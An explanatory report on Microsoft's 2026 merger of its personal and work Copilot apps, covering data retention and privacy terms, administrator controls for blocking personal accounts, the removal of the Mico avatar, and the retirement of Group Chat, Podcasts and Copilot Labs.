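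Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes how Copilot Chat handles a prompt from a work account. Copilot first runs safety checks on the prompt. If web search is on, it turns the prompt into a few search words and sends them to Bing. It then passes the prompt and any search results to the language model. Before the employee sees the answer, Copilot saves the prompt and answer within the organisation's tenant in Exchange, Microsoft's email system. Files the employee uploads go to OneDrive for Business.

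Microsoft wrote that description before the merger, but Microsoft has since said that Copilot Chat's new name brought no changes to data protection.

The saved copies sit in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. According to Microsoft, employees and administrators can't open the folder directly, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which organisations use to find records for lawsuits and investigations. Microsoft warns that broad mailbox searches also return Copilot chats unless the searcher excludes them.

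Deleting a work chat may not delete the organisation's saved copy. For example, if an organisation keeps Copilot messages for 30 days and an employee deletes a chat after ten, the chat disappears from the app. Compliance staff can still find it until the 30 days are up, and usually for a few days after that. A legal hold can keep it for longer. If the employee leaves, the organisation can still search any messages it was required to keep.

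When someone uses a personal account, Copilot keeps their chats in their own history. Microsoft says they can export or delete all of it through its privacy dashboard. According to Office Watch, Microsoft also says employers cannot see personal activity.

That assurance may have an exception. Microsoft's guide to retention policies lists the consumer version of Copilot, along with ChatGPT and Google Gemini, among the outside AI apps whose prompts and answers an organisation can keep. The organisation must first set up a separate policy to capture them. The guide still refers to a separate consumer version, so it is unclear whether such a policy applies to the personal side of the merged app.

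### Which terms apply

| | Personal account | Work account |
|---|---|---|
| Main terms | Microsoft Services Agreement, Copilot Terms of Use and Privacy Statement | Data Protection Addendum and Product Terms |
| Where chats are kept | The account holder's chat history | The employee's mailbox in the organisation's tenant |
| Who can search them | The account holder | The employee, and the organisation's administrators and compliance staff |
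| Who controls deletion | The account holder | The organisation, through its retention policies |
| Used to train foundation models | No | No |

Under the terms for organisations, Microsoft is a data processor, which means it handles data on the organisation's instructions. Microsoft says the same commitments protect the organisation's emails and files. For a personal account, the agreement is between Microsoft and the individual, on the consumer terms that Microsoft lists for the merged app.

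Web searches are an exception on the work side. The search queries that Copilot sends to Bing fall under Microsoft's consumer agreement and Privacy Statement, and as an independent data controller, Microsoft is itself responsible for how it handles them. In *Privacy and protections*, Microsoft says it leaves out the names of the user and the organisation and does not share the queries with advertisers.

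The query Copilot sends to Bing can still contain sensitive words. In Microsoft's example, an employee asks about a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", which includes the company's name but leaves out the acquisition. Copilot may also send a very short prompt in full.

The merger changed Microsoft's rule on training AI with data from personal accounts. In the old consumer app, Microsoft used people's conversations to train its AI models unless they opted out or belonged to an exempt group, such as users under 18. In the merged app, it does not use prompts, answers or file contents to train foundation models. The new rule applies only after someone updates to the new version, so two people with personal accounts could have different rules during the migration.

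Microsoft can also use personal chats to personalise Bing, Edge and its news service MSN, unless the account holder turns this off. According to Microsoft, people without a Microsoft 365 subscription may see ads in Copilot, and personalised ads can draw on past chats and details Copilot has saved. Account holders can turn off personalised ads with a separate setting.

### How to tell which account is active

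The merger introduced the background colour and the "Work" label, while the green shield already existed. The fourth cue, a footer with the organisation's logo, is optional.

| Cue | When it appears | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour | With both kinds of account, in different colours | Web, Windows and Mac |
| "Work" label under the user's profile | With a work account | Web, Windows and Mac |
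| Green shield | With a work account | Microsoft's August notice gives no list |
| Organisation's logo at the bottom of the Chat screen | With a work account, if an administrator turns it on | Web, Windows, Mac, Android and iPhone |

Microsoft's notice is slightly ambiguous about whether phones show the colour. Microsoft mentions the colour and the "Work" label together, then says they are "available in the web and desktop apps", which could refer to both or only to the label. Either way, people on phones cannot count on seeing the label.

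The shield icon means the protections for organisations apply. Marquette University's *What is Enterprise Data Protection (EDP)?* tells staff and students to hover over it to confirm this. The university considers this check most important at copilot.microsoft.com, where people can chat without signing in.

The footer works on phones but is off by default. An administrator can show the organisation's logo alone or with the words "Approved by", "Provided by" or "Managed by". Everyone in the organisation sees the same logo, although Microsoft plans to allow different logos for different groups. Microsoft expected to finish releasing the footer in mid-September, about a month after the merged app first reached phones.

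Most of these cues mark the work side, so someone about to paste company material into a personal chat would have to notice that the label, shield or logo was missing. Only the background colour directly marks the personal side, and it helps only people who have learned which colour goes with which account.

### Blocking personal accounts

Before the merger, an organisation could keep personal Copilot off its computers by blocking the service's web address and removing the consumer app. In April 2026 Microsoft released a policy for uninstalling the consumer app from work computers that also had the business app. The policy applied only if the employee had not installed the consumer app themselves and nobody had opened it in the previous 28 days, according to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026).

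Those methods are no longer enough. Personal and work Copilot now share an app, and Fowler found that people could also reach personal Copilot at copilot.cloud.microsoft, the new address for work accounts. If an organisation blocks only copilot.microsoft.com, personal Copilot is still available at the new address, but blocking both addresses cuts off work Copilot in the browser.

Microsoft's solution is Tenant Restrictions, an Entra ID feature that controls which outside accounts people can use on an organisation's devices or network. Tenant Restrictions treats all personal accounts as members of one special tenant. An administrator blocks that tenant, then enforces the block on the organisation's computers.

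Fowler describes three ways to do the second step. The organisation can use Global Secure Access, Microsoft's service for controlling network connections, but adopting it for this purpose alone would be a large project. It can also filter sign-ins through its own web proxy, which is complicated to set up. The third option is a Windows policy, which was still in preview and covers only Windows computers the organisation manages.

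Fowler tried the Windows policy, and it stopped personal accounts from signing in. But the apps kept prompting for a password or showed a generic error, without indicating that the organisation had blocked the account. Fowler concluded that Copilot had no block of its own and only reacted to the failed sign-in.

Asböck, the systems engineer who had tested the new desktop app, reported the same result in Topedia's *Restricting the new Copilot desktop app with Entra ID Tenant Restrictions*. If the app had already stored a personal sign-in, it got stuck loading the account until he quit and reopened the app. This confusing behaviour was specific to personal accounts. A work account from an organisation he had not allowed produced a clear message that access was blocked.

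The policy also changes how people sign in to Teams, Outlook, Edge and the Office programs, so Asböck recommends testing it on a few computers first. In his own test, he lost access to some settings in Microsoft's Azure cloud service for other tenants he managed. Administrators can change the rule to allow personal accounts again, but Asböck advises waiting at least 12 hours for the change to take effect.

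Microsoft told administrators that they could "continue" to use Tenant Restrictions, and the feature itself had not changed. But the word was misleading for organisations that had relied on a web block, because they now had to learn a broader and more disruptive control. When Fowler asked Copilot in the Microsoft 365 admin centre how to set up the block, it described an option that did not exist.

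### Application IDs and the Recall filter

Microsoft kept the business app's application ID, which Entra ID uses to identify the app. Administrators can attach rules to this ID, so the new name and icon do not affect those rules.

Topedia lists two IDs that Asböck had to allow so that people could use the merged app with another organisation's accounts. One belongs to "OfficeHome" and covers the desktop app. The other belongs to "Microsoft 365 App Catalog Services" and covers Copilot Chat. An administrator who searched only for "Copilot" could easily miss both.

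Microsoft says on its support page that an organisation's rules apply when people use Copilot with a work or school account. Keeping the ID does not extend those rules to personal accounts.

The filter for Recall, the Windows screenshot feature, instead identifies each program by its Windows app ID or file name, according to Microsoft's description of the policy. This is probably why a filter for the old consumer app does not carry over to the merged app, which is a different program from the one on the list.

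Administrators have to add the merged app to the list of apps excluded from Recall, and the change takes effect only after the computer restarts. They can set this policy only on the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows, though users can also exclude apps in their own Recall settings.

Microsoft included the Recall instructions in its notice to administrators, but this step would be easy to miss. On its separate support page for users, Microsoft said that neither users nor administrators had to prepare, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Unifies Copilot Apps for Work, School and Personal Accounts* reported the same.

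### A client contract in the wrong chat

Suppose an employee of a design firm has both accounts in the merged app. At lunch she uses her personal account to plan a holiday. An hour later she pastes a client's contract into the open Copilot window and asks for a summary.

The boundary does not prevent this, because she copied the text herself and Copilot moved nothing between her accounts. Copilot treats the text as data entered under a personal account. The boundary also makes the mistake harder for the firm to find, because personal data does not flow to the work side. The contract will not appear when the firm searches her Copilot chats in her work mailbox.

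The contract is now in her personal chat history, under Microsoft's consumer terms, and would stay there if she left the firm. Microsoft would not use it to train foundation models, but Copilot might remember details from it. To remove everything, she would have to delete the chat and check Copilot's saved memories, which Microsoft says have their own delete button in settings.

Tenant Restrictions could have prevented the mistake by blocking her personal account on her work computer, but the Windows version would not have stopped her from doing the same on her own phone. A different background colour might have made her pause, but she could still have continued. If the firm had a policy that captured prompts from consumer AI apps, it might have a copy of the contract text, but only after she had sent it.

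The firm's other controls would not have helped. Rules attached to the application ID apply to her work account, which she was not using. A Recall filter would only stop Recall from saving screenshots of the chat on her computer.

She could have avoided the problem by switching to her work account first. Microsoft's terms for organisations protect company material that an employee pastes into Copilot Chat under a work account, even if the employee has no paid seat.

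The opposite mistake could be worse for her. If she asked about a medical problem under her work account, Copilot would save the question in her work mailbox. The firm's compliance staff might find it even after she deleted the chat.

### Using both accounts at once

The merged app can store sign-ins for both accounts, but it loads only one at a time. Copilot's memory is also divided by account. Microsoft says work insights, the details Copilot learns from someone's work content, are available only when that person is signed in with a work account.

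The Office programs are more complicated because they can use both accounts at once. When someone uses Copilot from a personal subscription on a work document, the personal account gives them the right to use Copilot, and the work account gives them access to the file.

Microsoft applies the protections of whichever account opened the file. If the design firm's employee opened the client contract from the firm's SharePoint, an online file store, and summarised it with her own subscription, the firm's terms would cover her prompts and the firm could audit what she had done. Baroudi (2025) says in *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work* that the personal account never gains access to the file. Different terms can apply if she pastes the contract's text into a personal chat instead of using Copilot in Word, even with the same subscription.

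With this kind of access, Copilot can answer questions about the open document and help edit it, but it can't search the organisation's emails, meetings and files. Baroudi wrote that it could work only with the open document, but Microsoft's current table also lists drafting new text from specific documents that the user can open.

Microsoft turned the feature on by default for commercial customers, and some administrators objected in the comments under Baroudi's post. One called it a backdoor that took authority away from IT departments. Another had disabled it almost immediately, arguing that employees would feel pressure to spend their own money to keep up with colleagues. A Microsoft employee replied that organisations could turn it off, which answers the complaint about control, though the feature stays on unless they do.

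None of these objections was about data leaking to a personal account. By Microsoft's description, the accounts stay separate here too, because Copilot treats the whole exchange as work.

### School pupils

A 15-year-old whose school account does not include Copilot Chat could still use Copilot in the merged app on a school computer by signing in with a personal account that has access, unless the school has blocked personal sign-ins. Microsoft's boundary between the accounts would keep those chats out of the school's records and exempt them from the school's rules for Copilot.

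Microsoft says it does not show personalised ads in Copilot to anyone under 18, whatever their settings. It can still choose other ads based on the most recent part of a conversation if the user has no subscription.

Fowler points out that Tenant Restrictions cannot set a separate rule on personal accounts for each user, so a school would find it hard to use them to block pupils but not teachers. But Asböck applied the Windows policy to a chosen group of computers, so a school could probably apply it only to pupils' computers. The policy would not affect a pupil's own device at home.

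### The risk of using the wrong account

No published report since August appears to describe data passing between someone's personal and work accounts in the merged app. Fowler and Asböck both had sign-in problems, but neither described chats or files appearing under the wrong account. However, they were testing how to block accounts, not looking for leaks. Users on Microsoft's forum reported missing chats, but none said the chats had turned up in another account.

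Critics worry more about people making mistakes. Office Watch argues that having both accounts in one app makes it much easier to paste company material into a personal chat, and advises readers to check which account they are using first. Collab365's *Microsoft merges two Copilot apps into one new branded experience* says that half the questions people ask staff who help colleagues adopt Copilot already amount to "which Copilot is this?"

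Microsoft says that people could already switch accounts in the business app, and that the new cues make the active account clearer. futurework.blog agrees that the merged app makes it "much more obvious where you are".

Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different people. The risk of choosing the wrong account has probably fallen for people who already used both accounts in the business app, since they have the same switcher and better cues. People who used the consumer app for personal chats and the business app for work no longer have separate icons and windows, so they are probably more likely to make a mistake, especially on a phone, where there may be fewer cues. Neither Microsoft nor Office Watch gives figures for how often people choose the wrong account.

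If an employee pasted a work contract into the old consumer app by mistake, Microsoft could use it to train its AI models unless the employee had opted out or was exempt. Microsoft does not train on a contract pasted into a personal account in the merged app, but the contract is still outside the employer's control.

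## Mico's removal from voice conversations

Mico was the animated face of Copilot's voice mode. Microsoft launched the character on 23 October 2025 and began removing it from voice conversations ten months later, as part of the merger. Mico remains in Learn Live, Copilot's spoken tutoring mode.

### What Mico looked like and how it reacted

Mico was a floating cartoon face shaped like a blob or a flame, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025). It changed colour and spun during a conversation, and its expression responded to what the person was saying, changing almost immediately if they mentioned something sad. The name referred to Microsoft Copilot.

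On phones, Mico also appeared on the app's home page, as TestingCatalog's *Microsoft Copilot update brings Clippy, Mico and group chat* reported. Tapping Mico changed its shape, and users could pick its colour with a theme button or by asking Copilot. If they kept tapping, Mico turned into Clippy, the paper clip that offered unwanted advice in Microsoft Office in the late 1990s.

Microsoft released Mico only in the United States at first. Some early reports, including Engadget's *Mico is Microsoft's Clippy for the AI age*, added Britain and Canada. Engadget cited The Verge, which had taken the longer list from a draft of Microsoft's announcement and later corrected its article. The final announcement listed Mico as available only in the US. Windows Central's *Meet the new face of Copilot* predicted that Britain and Canada would follow within weeks.

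Reports also disagreed about whether Mico was on by default. Warren wrote in The Verge's *Meet Mico, Microsoft's AI version of Clippy* that Microsoft was turning the character on by default in voice mode and that people could turn it off. Windows Central reported that users would not see Mico unless they enabled it. Microsoft called the character "optional", which fits both accounts. Warren is more likely to be right, having interviewed Jacob Andreou, who presented Mico at the launch. The Associated Press, which also interviewed Andreou, described Mico as easy to shut off, which suggests that it was on by default.

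Windows Central may have been thinking of an earlier test. In July 2025, Microsoft tested a similar blob, called Copilot Appearance, with a limited group of people who used Copilot in a browser. It was off by default. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft unveils ‘Copilot Appearance,’ a virtual companion that smiles and ages*, users turned it on by starting a voice chat, opening the voice settings with the gear button and using a switch labelled "Appearance". Mico's switch may have been in the same place, but none of the launch reports gives the steps.

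### Why Microsoft gave Copilot a face

Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran consumer Copilot, had argued for an assistant with a personality since before Mico existed. He had co-founded Inflection, a start-up that promoted its chatbot, Pi, as emotionally intelligent. Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft bets on friendlier AI companion called Mico* (2025).

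During Microsoft's 50th-anniversary celebrations in 2025, Suleyman said that an AI companion would have its own name and style, and perhaps its own appearance and expressions. PC Gamer criticized the idea in the headline of *Microsoft's head of AI wants to create an artificial overly-attached companion*. That May, Nolan's *Microsoft wants its AI Copilot app to lure Gen Z from rivals* (2025) described a plan to win over young people with AI that behaved more like an empathetic companion than an ordinary digital assistant.

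In July, Suleyman said that Copilot would have "a kind of permanent identity", live in its own room and grow older, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Copilot will evolve into a "real friend"*. He liked well-worn objects because scuff marks make them feel like their owner's own, and he wanted software to show its age in a similar way. Microsoft's launch announcement for Mico that October did not mention a room or ageing.

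Microsoft also had a commercial reason to try competing on something other than the quality of Copilot's answers. Copilot was far behind ChatGPT, and if the leading assistants all answer about equally well, people may choose the one they most enjoy using.

Microsoft also hoped that Mico's face would help the many people who feel awkward talking to a computer. Some users had asked for something to look at during voice chats, according to Thurrott. Microsoft responded to them with a separate experiment that came after the first blob and used 40 human-like animated portraits. Their requests show some demand for a visual presence, though not necessarily for a blob.

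Suleyman did set limits, writing in August 2025 that Microsoft should build AI for people and not "to be a digital person". That principle is hard to reconcile with an assistant that has a home and grows old, but it fits Mico, a blob with a simple face, quite well. In the launch announcement he also said Microsoft was not trying to maximise the time people spent with Copilot.

Andreou, who then ran product and growth at Microsoft AI, made much the same case to the press. He told Warren that with Mico, people would forget about the technology and "just start talking to this cute orb and build this connection with it". He told the Associated Press that some developers avoided giving AI any kind of body while others were making AI girlfriends, and that neither approach appealed to Microsoft. He also warned that an assistant that agrees with everything may please people for a while but does not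 bring them closer to their goals.

Microsoft withdrew Mico from voice conversations after Andreou took over Copilot. GeekWire's *Farewell, Mico* (2026) describes the character as a bet on warmth and personality made under Suleyman. This is a fair description of the strategy, but it omits that Andreou had promoted Mico himself. In his July 2026 memo, he told staff that Copilot should be "optimized for outcomes", which is close to what he had said about users' goals nine months earlier. By then he seems to have dropped the other part of his argument, that people should feel a connection with the assistant.

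One possible explanation for the change comes from Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who told the Associated Press at the launch that the right amount of personality depends on who uses the product. He said people who distrust machines may do better with one that feels slightly human, while those who use advanced coding tools may want the product to act like a machine. By his reasoning, even if the consumer app's users had liked the cartoon face, it suited the merged app less well because that app had office users and planned coding tools.

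### What changed in August 2026

Microsoft tied Mico's removal from voice conversations to the gradual account updates, so users whose accounts were updated late could keep Mico for weeks after 18 August. The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) gave that date for the removal.

Only Mico's animation disappears. People can still speak to Copilot and hear it reply, and their old voice conversations move to the merged app with their other chats. Anyone who had already turned Mico off would see no difference.

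Users who had customised Mico lost their saved colours and looks. Microsoft suggested taking a screenshot before the update of any look they liked. The company said it had no more details to share about whether Mico might return to voice conversations.

### Mico was already a tutor

Microsoft released Learn Live and Mico together in October 2025, at first only in the United States. It described Learn Live as a Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions and guiding the student towards an answer. A student preparing for an exam or practising a language could talk through the material while Copilot used visual cues and an interactive whiteboard.

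Mico was in Learn Live from the start. Warren, Engadget and InfoQ (2025) all reported that the new mode would turn the character into a tutor, and the Associated Press noted that Mico wore glasses in "study" mode. Microsoft's launch announcement, though, introduced Mico and Learn Live under different headings and did not mention the character in its description of the tutor.

Microsoft had tested Mico as a tutor before the launch. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests Mico, a new tutor for Copilot Study Mode* described a yellow character named Mico, with a hat and glasses, that stood beside a virtual board and asked what the student would like to learn. When asked to show something on the board, Mico acknowledged the request but the board did not change, so the feature was evidently unfinished.

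In August 2026, Microsoft removed Mico from voice conversations but kept the character in Learn Live. On its support page, the company says both that Mico "is moving to Learn Live" and that it "continues in Learn Live". The first wording is misleading, but several news reports followed it, including Notebookcheck's *Microsoft retires its AI companion from Copilot Voice* (2026), which described a move from the chatbot to the classroom.

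Microsoft also used the name Mico for a chat participant in GroupMe, its group messaging app. According to Microsoft's *What is Mico on GroupMe?*, Mico appeared in the member list and could see every message sent after it joined. People who objected had to leave the group or ask an administrator to remove it. Microsoft's August page about retired Copilot features covers voice conversations and Learn Live but not GroupMe.

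### Microsoft's explanation and the press's

Microsoft gave two reasons for the change. It said it had learned from Mico about warmth, expressiveness and how people want to talk with AI, and would use those lessons in Copilot. It also said Mico had the most room to grow in Learn Live, because tutoring sessions "give Mico more to react to and teach through".

Journalists mostly took this statement as a polite admission of failure. Engadget's *Mico, Microsoft's weird lil' AI guy, has been demoted* compared it to telling a child that the family dog has gone to live on a farm. The Next Web called it the sort of sentence a company writes when something hasn't worked. GeekWire was slightly kinder and suggested "semi-retirement", but also concluded that warmth and personality had not won users away from ChatGPT.

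Microsoft's second reason is plausible as far as it goes. Someone who asks Copilot for a recipe or a shop's opening hours gives an animated face little to respond to. An expressive character has more to do in tutoring, where a student gets answers right and wrong, hesitates and asks for another example, and the tutor can refer to a diagram on the whiteboard.

This explains why Mico is useful in Learn Live, where it already was, but not why it had to leave voice conversations. Microsoft could have developed the tutor further and kept the character in both places, with a switch for people who disliked it. The company did not say that Mico was distracting, expensive to run or unpopular. Nor did it claim that students learn more with Mico on the screen. A moving face might hold a student's attention or draw their eyes away from the whiteboard. Microsoft could test this by giving the same lesson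 with and without the character and comparing what students remember, but it cites no such test.

The merger may have contributed to Mico's removal. If the merged app is built on the old business app, Microsoft may have had to rebuild Mico to keep it in voice conversations. That would fit with users losing their saved looks. But Microsoft kept the animated tutor, so technical difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

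The claim that Mico failed is no better documented. Neither Microsoft nor the press reported how many people saw the character, how many turned it off, or whether those who kept it talked to Copilot more. The Next Web relied on Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users, which covers the whole consumer app. Many of those users may only have typed to Copilot, in which case they would rarely have seen Mico.

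Apptopia estimated that use of the app on American phones fell steeply between March and July 2026. This is a little more relevant, because Mico was available there throughout. It suggests that the character was not enough to keep people using the app, but it cannot show whether they left because of Mico or whether more would have left without it.

Microsoft probably has better evidence of Mico's popularity. According to its help page for Copilot Voice, the app asks for feedback at the end of every voice conversation, so the company could compare ratings from people who had Mico on with ratings from those who had turned it off. If Mico was on by default, the share of people who turned it off would also be a better measure of its popularity than the number who saw it.

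For now, the change of strategy is the best-supported explanation. Microsoft began removing Mico from voice conversations the month after Andreou's memo. He could have made that decision whether Mico was popular, disliked or mostly ignored.

Microsoft withdrew its earlier assistants for different reasons. Clippy interrupted people with unrequested help, and many hated it. "Microsoft pushed it, we resisted it and they got rid of it," Reimer said. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it in Office 2007. Cortana, a voice assistant named after a character in the Halo video games, lasted on Windows until 2023, when Microsoft retired the standalone app to make way for Copilot. Mico did not provoke the anger that Clippy had, and no new character replaced it. The Next Web called it the first of Microsoft's characters to go "for being unremarkable rather than embarrassing",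 though "embarrassing" is a poor description of Cortana, which Microsoft replaced with a newer product.

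## Group Chat, Podcasts and Copilot Labs

Microsoft kept Mico in one part of Copilot but removed Group Chat, Podcasts and Copilot Labs from the consumer app. Podcasts ended for everyone on 18 August 2026. Users lost Group Chat and Copilot Labs when Microsoft updated their accounts, on or after that date.

### What Group Chat did

Group Chat, which Microsoft first called Groups, let up to 32 people share one conversation with Copilot. Microsoft launched it on 23 October 2025, in the same release as Mico. People joined through a link and all saw the same chat history as it grew, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot introduces a group chat feature*. Copilot could summarise the discussion, suggest options and divide up tasks. Friends planning a weekend away could ask it to compare places to stay, then list who was booking what.

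The feature launched first in the United States. Microsoft expected to release it elsewhere within weeks, according to Windows Report's *Copilot Fall Update Brings Mico Avatar, Memory, and Collaboration Tools*.

Microsoft introduced Groups with the line "AI should be social, not isolating". It seems to have been responding to a worry about Suleyman's idea of an AI companion, that people might talk to it instead of to each other. Microsoft began withdrawing the feature less than ten months later.

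Because Microsoft updated accounts in batches, members of the same group could lose access at different times. Guests who opened a chat through an invitation link might see a notice that Group Chat was ending, and could no longer take part once Microsoft had updated their accounts.

### Conflicting statements about old group chats

Microsoft published two conflicting answers about what would happen to group conversations. On 13 August, it wrote in its Q&A on retired features that threads, messages and images "will not carry forward after your account updates". Its main support page about the merger apparently gave the same answer at first, because Windows Central reported that day that everything in group chats would be lost.

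By 15 August, Microsoft had changed the main page to tell users that group chats "will be migrated as individual chats". Each person would keep their own messages and anything they had created, in what would look like an ordinary conversation with Copilot. They would lose access to other people's prompts and images, and could not continue the chat as a group.

Microsoft did not correct the other page, where it was still telling users on 28 August that they would lose their group chat history. It had edited the questions and answers there after 13 August, adding 18 August as the date when account updates would begin.

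Press reports on what would happen to group chats followed whichever answer was current at the time. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is finally ending the Copilot app mess* told readers to copy anything they wanted to keep, because group threads would be lost. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026), which cited The Verge, gave the same advice. Four days later, Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot* reported that the chats would become one-to-one conversations, and Office Watch's *Microsoft’s Copilot Merge Eats Your OneDrive Space and Cuts Features* reported the same in late August.

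The second answer is more likely to be right, because Microsoft replaced the first answer with it on the main page and it describes in some detail what people would keep and lose. But Notebookcheck and Office Watch seem to have relied on that page, and neither describes opening an old group chat after an account had moved. No published first-hand account appears to show which answer is right.

Even if Microsoft converted the chats, some of them must have been hard to follow. If one friend asked Copilot for a list of hotels and another replied that the second hotel looked cheaper, the friend who replied would keep that reply but lose the request. Microsoft does not say whether that friend would also keep Copilot's list, which answered someone else's prompt.

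Microsoft warned on both pages that people would lose images shared by others, so anyone who wanted to keep them had to download them before the update, whichever answer was correct.

### What people could try in Copilot Labs

Copilot Labs was the part of the consumer app where Microsoft tested unfinished ideas. Microsoft announced it on 1 October 2024 in *Introducing Copilot Labs and Copilot Vision*. Labs started with a select group of users and one experiment, Think Deeper, according to Neowin's *Copilot labs*. Microsoft later described Labs as open to all Copilot users, though it still limited access to some experiments.

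| Experiment | What it did | What became of it, or who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Think Deeper | Took longer over a difficult question to give a fuller answer | Became a standard free feature |
| Copilot Vision | Answered questions about what was on the user's screen | Became a standard free feature |
| Podcasts | Made spoken programmes on request | Outgrew Labs, then ended on 18 August 2026 |
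| Copilot Actions | Carried out tasks on websites, such as booking a table | In 2025, Copilot Pro subscribers in the US |
| Copilot Gaming Experiences | Generated a playable scene in the style of Quake II | Anyone with a desktop browser and keyboard |
| Copilot 3D | Turned a flat picture into a 3D object | Certain Copilot users |
| Copilot Portraits | Added a choice of 40 animated faces to voice chats | A limited experiment |

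Some of these were close to being products. Copilot Actions clicked, scrolled and typed in its own web browser, which ran on Microsoft's computers. It paused for approval before steps such as buying something or sending an email, and the user could take control at any point.

Others were mainly demonstrations. Microsoft's *Copilot Gaming Experiences* offered about a minute of play based on the shooting game Quake II. An AI model trained on recordings of the game, rather than ordinary game software, generated each moment in response to the player's key presses.

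Users lost access to Copilot Labs when Microsoft updated their accounts. Anything they had made there, such as 3D objects or audio clips, did not move to the merged app, though pictures made in an ordinary Copilot chat moved automatically. Microsoft told users to download anything they wanted to keep from Labs before the update, and warned that the rest might no longer be available afterwards.

Microsoft suggested its early-access programme Frontier and MAI Playground as replacements. It also used Frontier in August to test the merged app's new web address. MAI stands for Microsoft AI, the division where Suleyman now builds models, so MAI Playground is presumably a place to try those models directly.

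Neither programme is an obvious place for a game demonstration or a tool that turns photographs into 3D objects. Microsoft said only that early-access features were "expected to be available" through such programmes and might differ from those in Labs. It did not name any experiment that would continue, or say whether people without a subscription could join Frontier. Office Watch regretted the closure because Labs had given people a less formal place to try new ideas.

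### How Podcasts worked

The Podcasts feature let users request a programme on almost any subject, which Copilot produced as a conversation between two artificial voices. Suleyman announced it on 4 April 2025 at Microsoft's 50th-anniversary event, and it was available in Labs by July.

At first, Copilot made podcasts only from web pages it found through Bing. The user typed a request such as "create a podcast that includes fun facts about dinosaurs", and Copilot sent a notification when the podcast was ready. People who had not signed in could request one podcast a month. Those with a free account had a weekly limit, and Copilot Pro subscribers could request almost as many as they liked, according to Microsoft. Everyone could also listen to podcasts Copilot had already made.

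The early version was only in English. Users could replay only their five most recent podcasts and could not share them or supply their own material. Microsoft removed several of these limits over the following year. By August 2026, Copilot could make podcasts from specific websites and uploaded documents, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026). Users also had a library of old episodes and could share them through links.

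Sean Endicott asked for a podcast about American football in Britain and was not impressed. In Windows Central's *Microsoft just pulled a Sony*, he compared the result to two bots reading out a Wikipedia page. The voices never interrupted each other, and one got the name of a European football federation wrong. He also complained that listeners had no way to check what they heard. This was a single test, but being unable to check the content matters more for someone learning a subject than for someone who wants a funny episode.

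### How people could save their podcasts

Microsoft set the same end date, 18 August 2026, for free and paying users. After that, nobody could make a new podcast or open an old one in Copilot, and links to shared episodes stopped working.

Microsoft originally planned to give people no way to keep their recordings. On 22 July, it answered "No" to the question of whether they could export or save old podcasts, explaining that Podcasts had never had that option. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Copilot Deep Research and Podcasts* called this worse than the loss of Deep Research, whose old reports would remain available, but also described Podcasts as less essential.

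Endicott acknowledged that Microsoft would have to build a download tool for a feature it was about to close. He still thought that if the company was confident enough to release Podcasts, it should let people keep what they had made.

By 8 August Microsoft had changed the answer to "Yes", telling users that they could download episodes from their podcast library. They could do so only on the web version of Copilot and had to save each episode separately. Microsoft did not explain the change, so it is unclear whether the criticism had any effect.

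Microsoft also recommended that users moving to the new version of Copilot before 18 August download their podcasts first. This mattered mainly to Windows Insiders due to move in the week of the announcement.

Someone who had only received a link to a podcast presumably had to ask its creator for a copy, because the download button was in the creator's library.

### Microsoft's public reasons and the July memo

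Microsoft gave reasons for withdrawing Group Chat and Labs, but not Podcasts. Its notice about Podcasts included the question of why the feature was no longer available, but the answer only repeated the end date and thanked customers for their feedback.

Microsoft said it was ending Group Chat to concentrate on "streamlined, high-quality interactions", and would apply what it had learned to other parts of Copilot. It said it was closing Labs to bring its early-access programmes together, so people could more easily find experiments and comment on them.

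In his July memo, Andreou had counted Podcasts and Labs among the things that weren't working. The extracts that The Decoder and others published do not mention Group Chat, so they do not show whether he thought the same of it.

The two explanations for closing Labs could both be true. If Microsoft wanted to make experiments easier to find, too few people had probably been finding them. But the memo's verdict seems harsh for a testing programme, because Think Deeper and Copilot Vision both became standard features, which is what Microsoft had hoped Labs would achieve.

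Microsoft's only explanation for retiring Podcasts is in the memo, which it did not publish. When the company ended Copilot Mode, a separate AI mode in its Edge browser, in May 2026, it announced that it was adding podcasts to Edge, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is killing Copilot Mode in Edge*. Microsoft's retirement notice covers the consumer Copilot app and does not mention Edge. The company may have lost confidence in Podcasts as a feature of the app while remaining interested in spoken summaries.

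Microsoft's reason for ending Group Chat, to make the app more streamlined, is the vaguest, since it could justify removing almost any feature. As with Mico, Microsoft may have had a more practical reason. It might have needed to rebuild Group Chat for the merged app and decided that too few people used it to justify the work.

Microsoft published no usage figures for any of the three features. Office Watch's *Microsoft Kills Copilot Podcasts and Labs* claimed that hardly anyone used either feature, but its figures cover paid business seats, so they would not include people making free podcasts at home. The Next Web also wrote that Microsoft was removing features "nobody used", but gave no numbers. Endicott said only that he doubted Podcasts was popular.

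Microsoft could have tested these claims. Copilot tracked which podcasts people had listened to and limited how many they could request, so the company must have had records of what people played and requested. In its notice, Microsoft acknowledged that "some customers" had used Podcasts, which could mean a few thousand people or several million.

### How much notice people had

Users had longer to prepare for the end of Podcasts than for the other closures.

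| Feature | Earliest known notice from Microsoft | When it ended | Shortest notice before 18 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | 22 July or slightly earlier | 18 August, for everyone | 27 days, with downloads available for at least the last 10 |
| Group Chat | 13 August | From 18 August, account by account | 5 days |
| Copilot Labs | 13 August | From 18 August, account by account | 5 days |

People who followed technology news could have learned about Podcasts and Labs a little earlier, from reports of Andreou's memo. Office Watch told readers to download their podcasts or keep the share links, but Microsoft offered no downloads at that stage, and the links stopped working in August along with everything else.

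Group Chat users had no such warning, because the reports of the memo did not mention their feature. Microsoft announced on a Thursday that Group Chat would end, and began the main account updates the following Tuesday. Someone away for a long weekend could have come back to find their friends' pictures gone. The few Windows Insiders who moved first may have had even less time.

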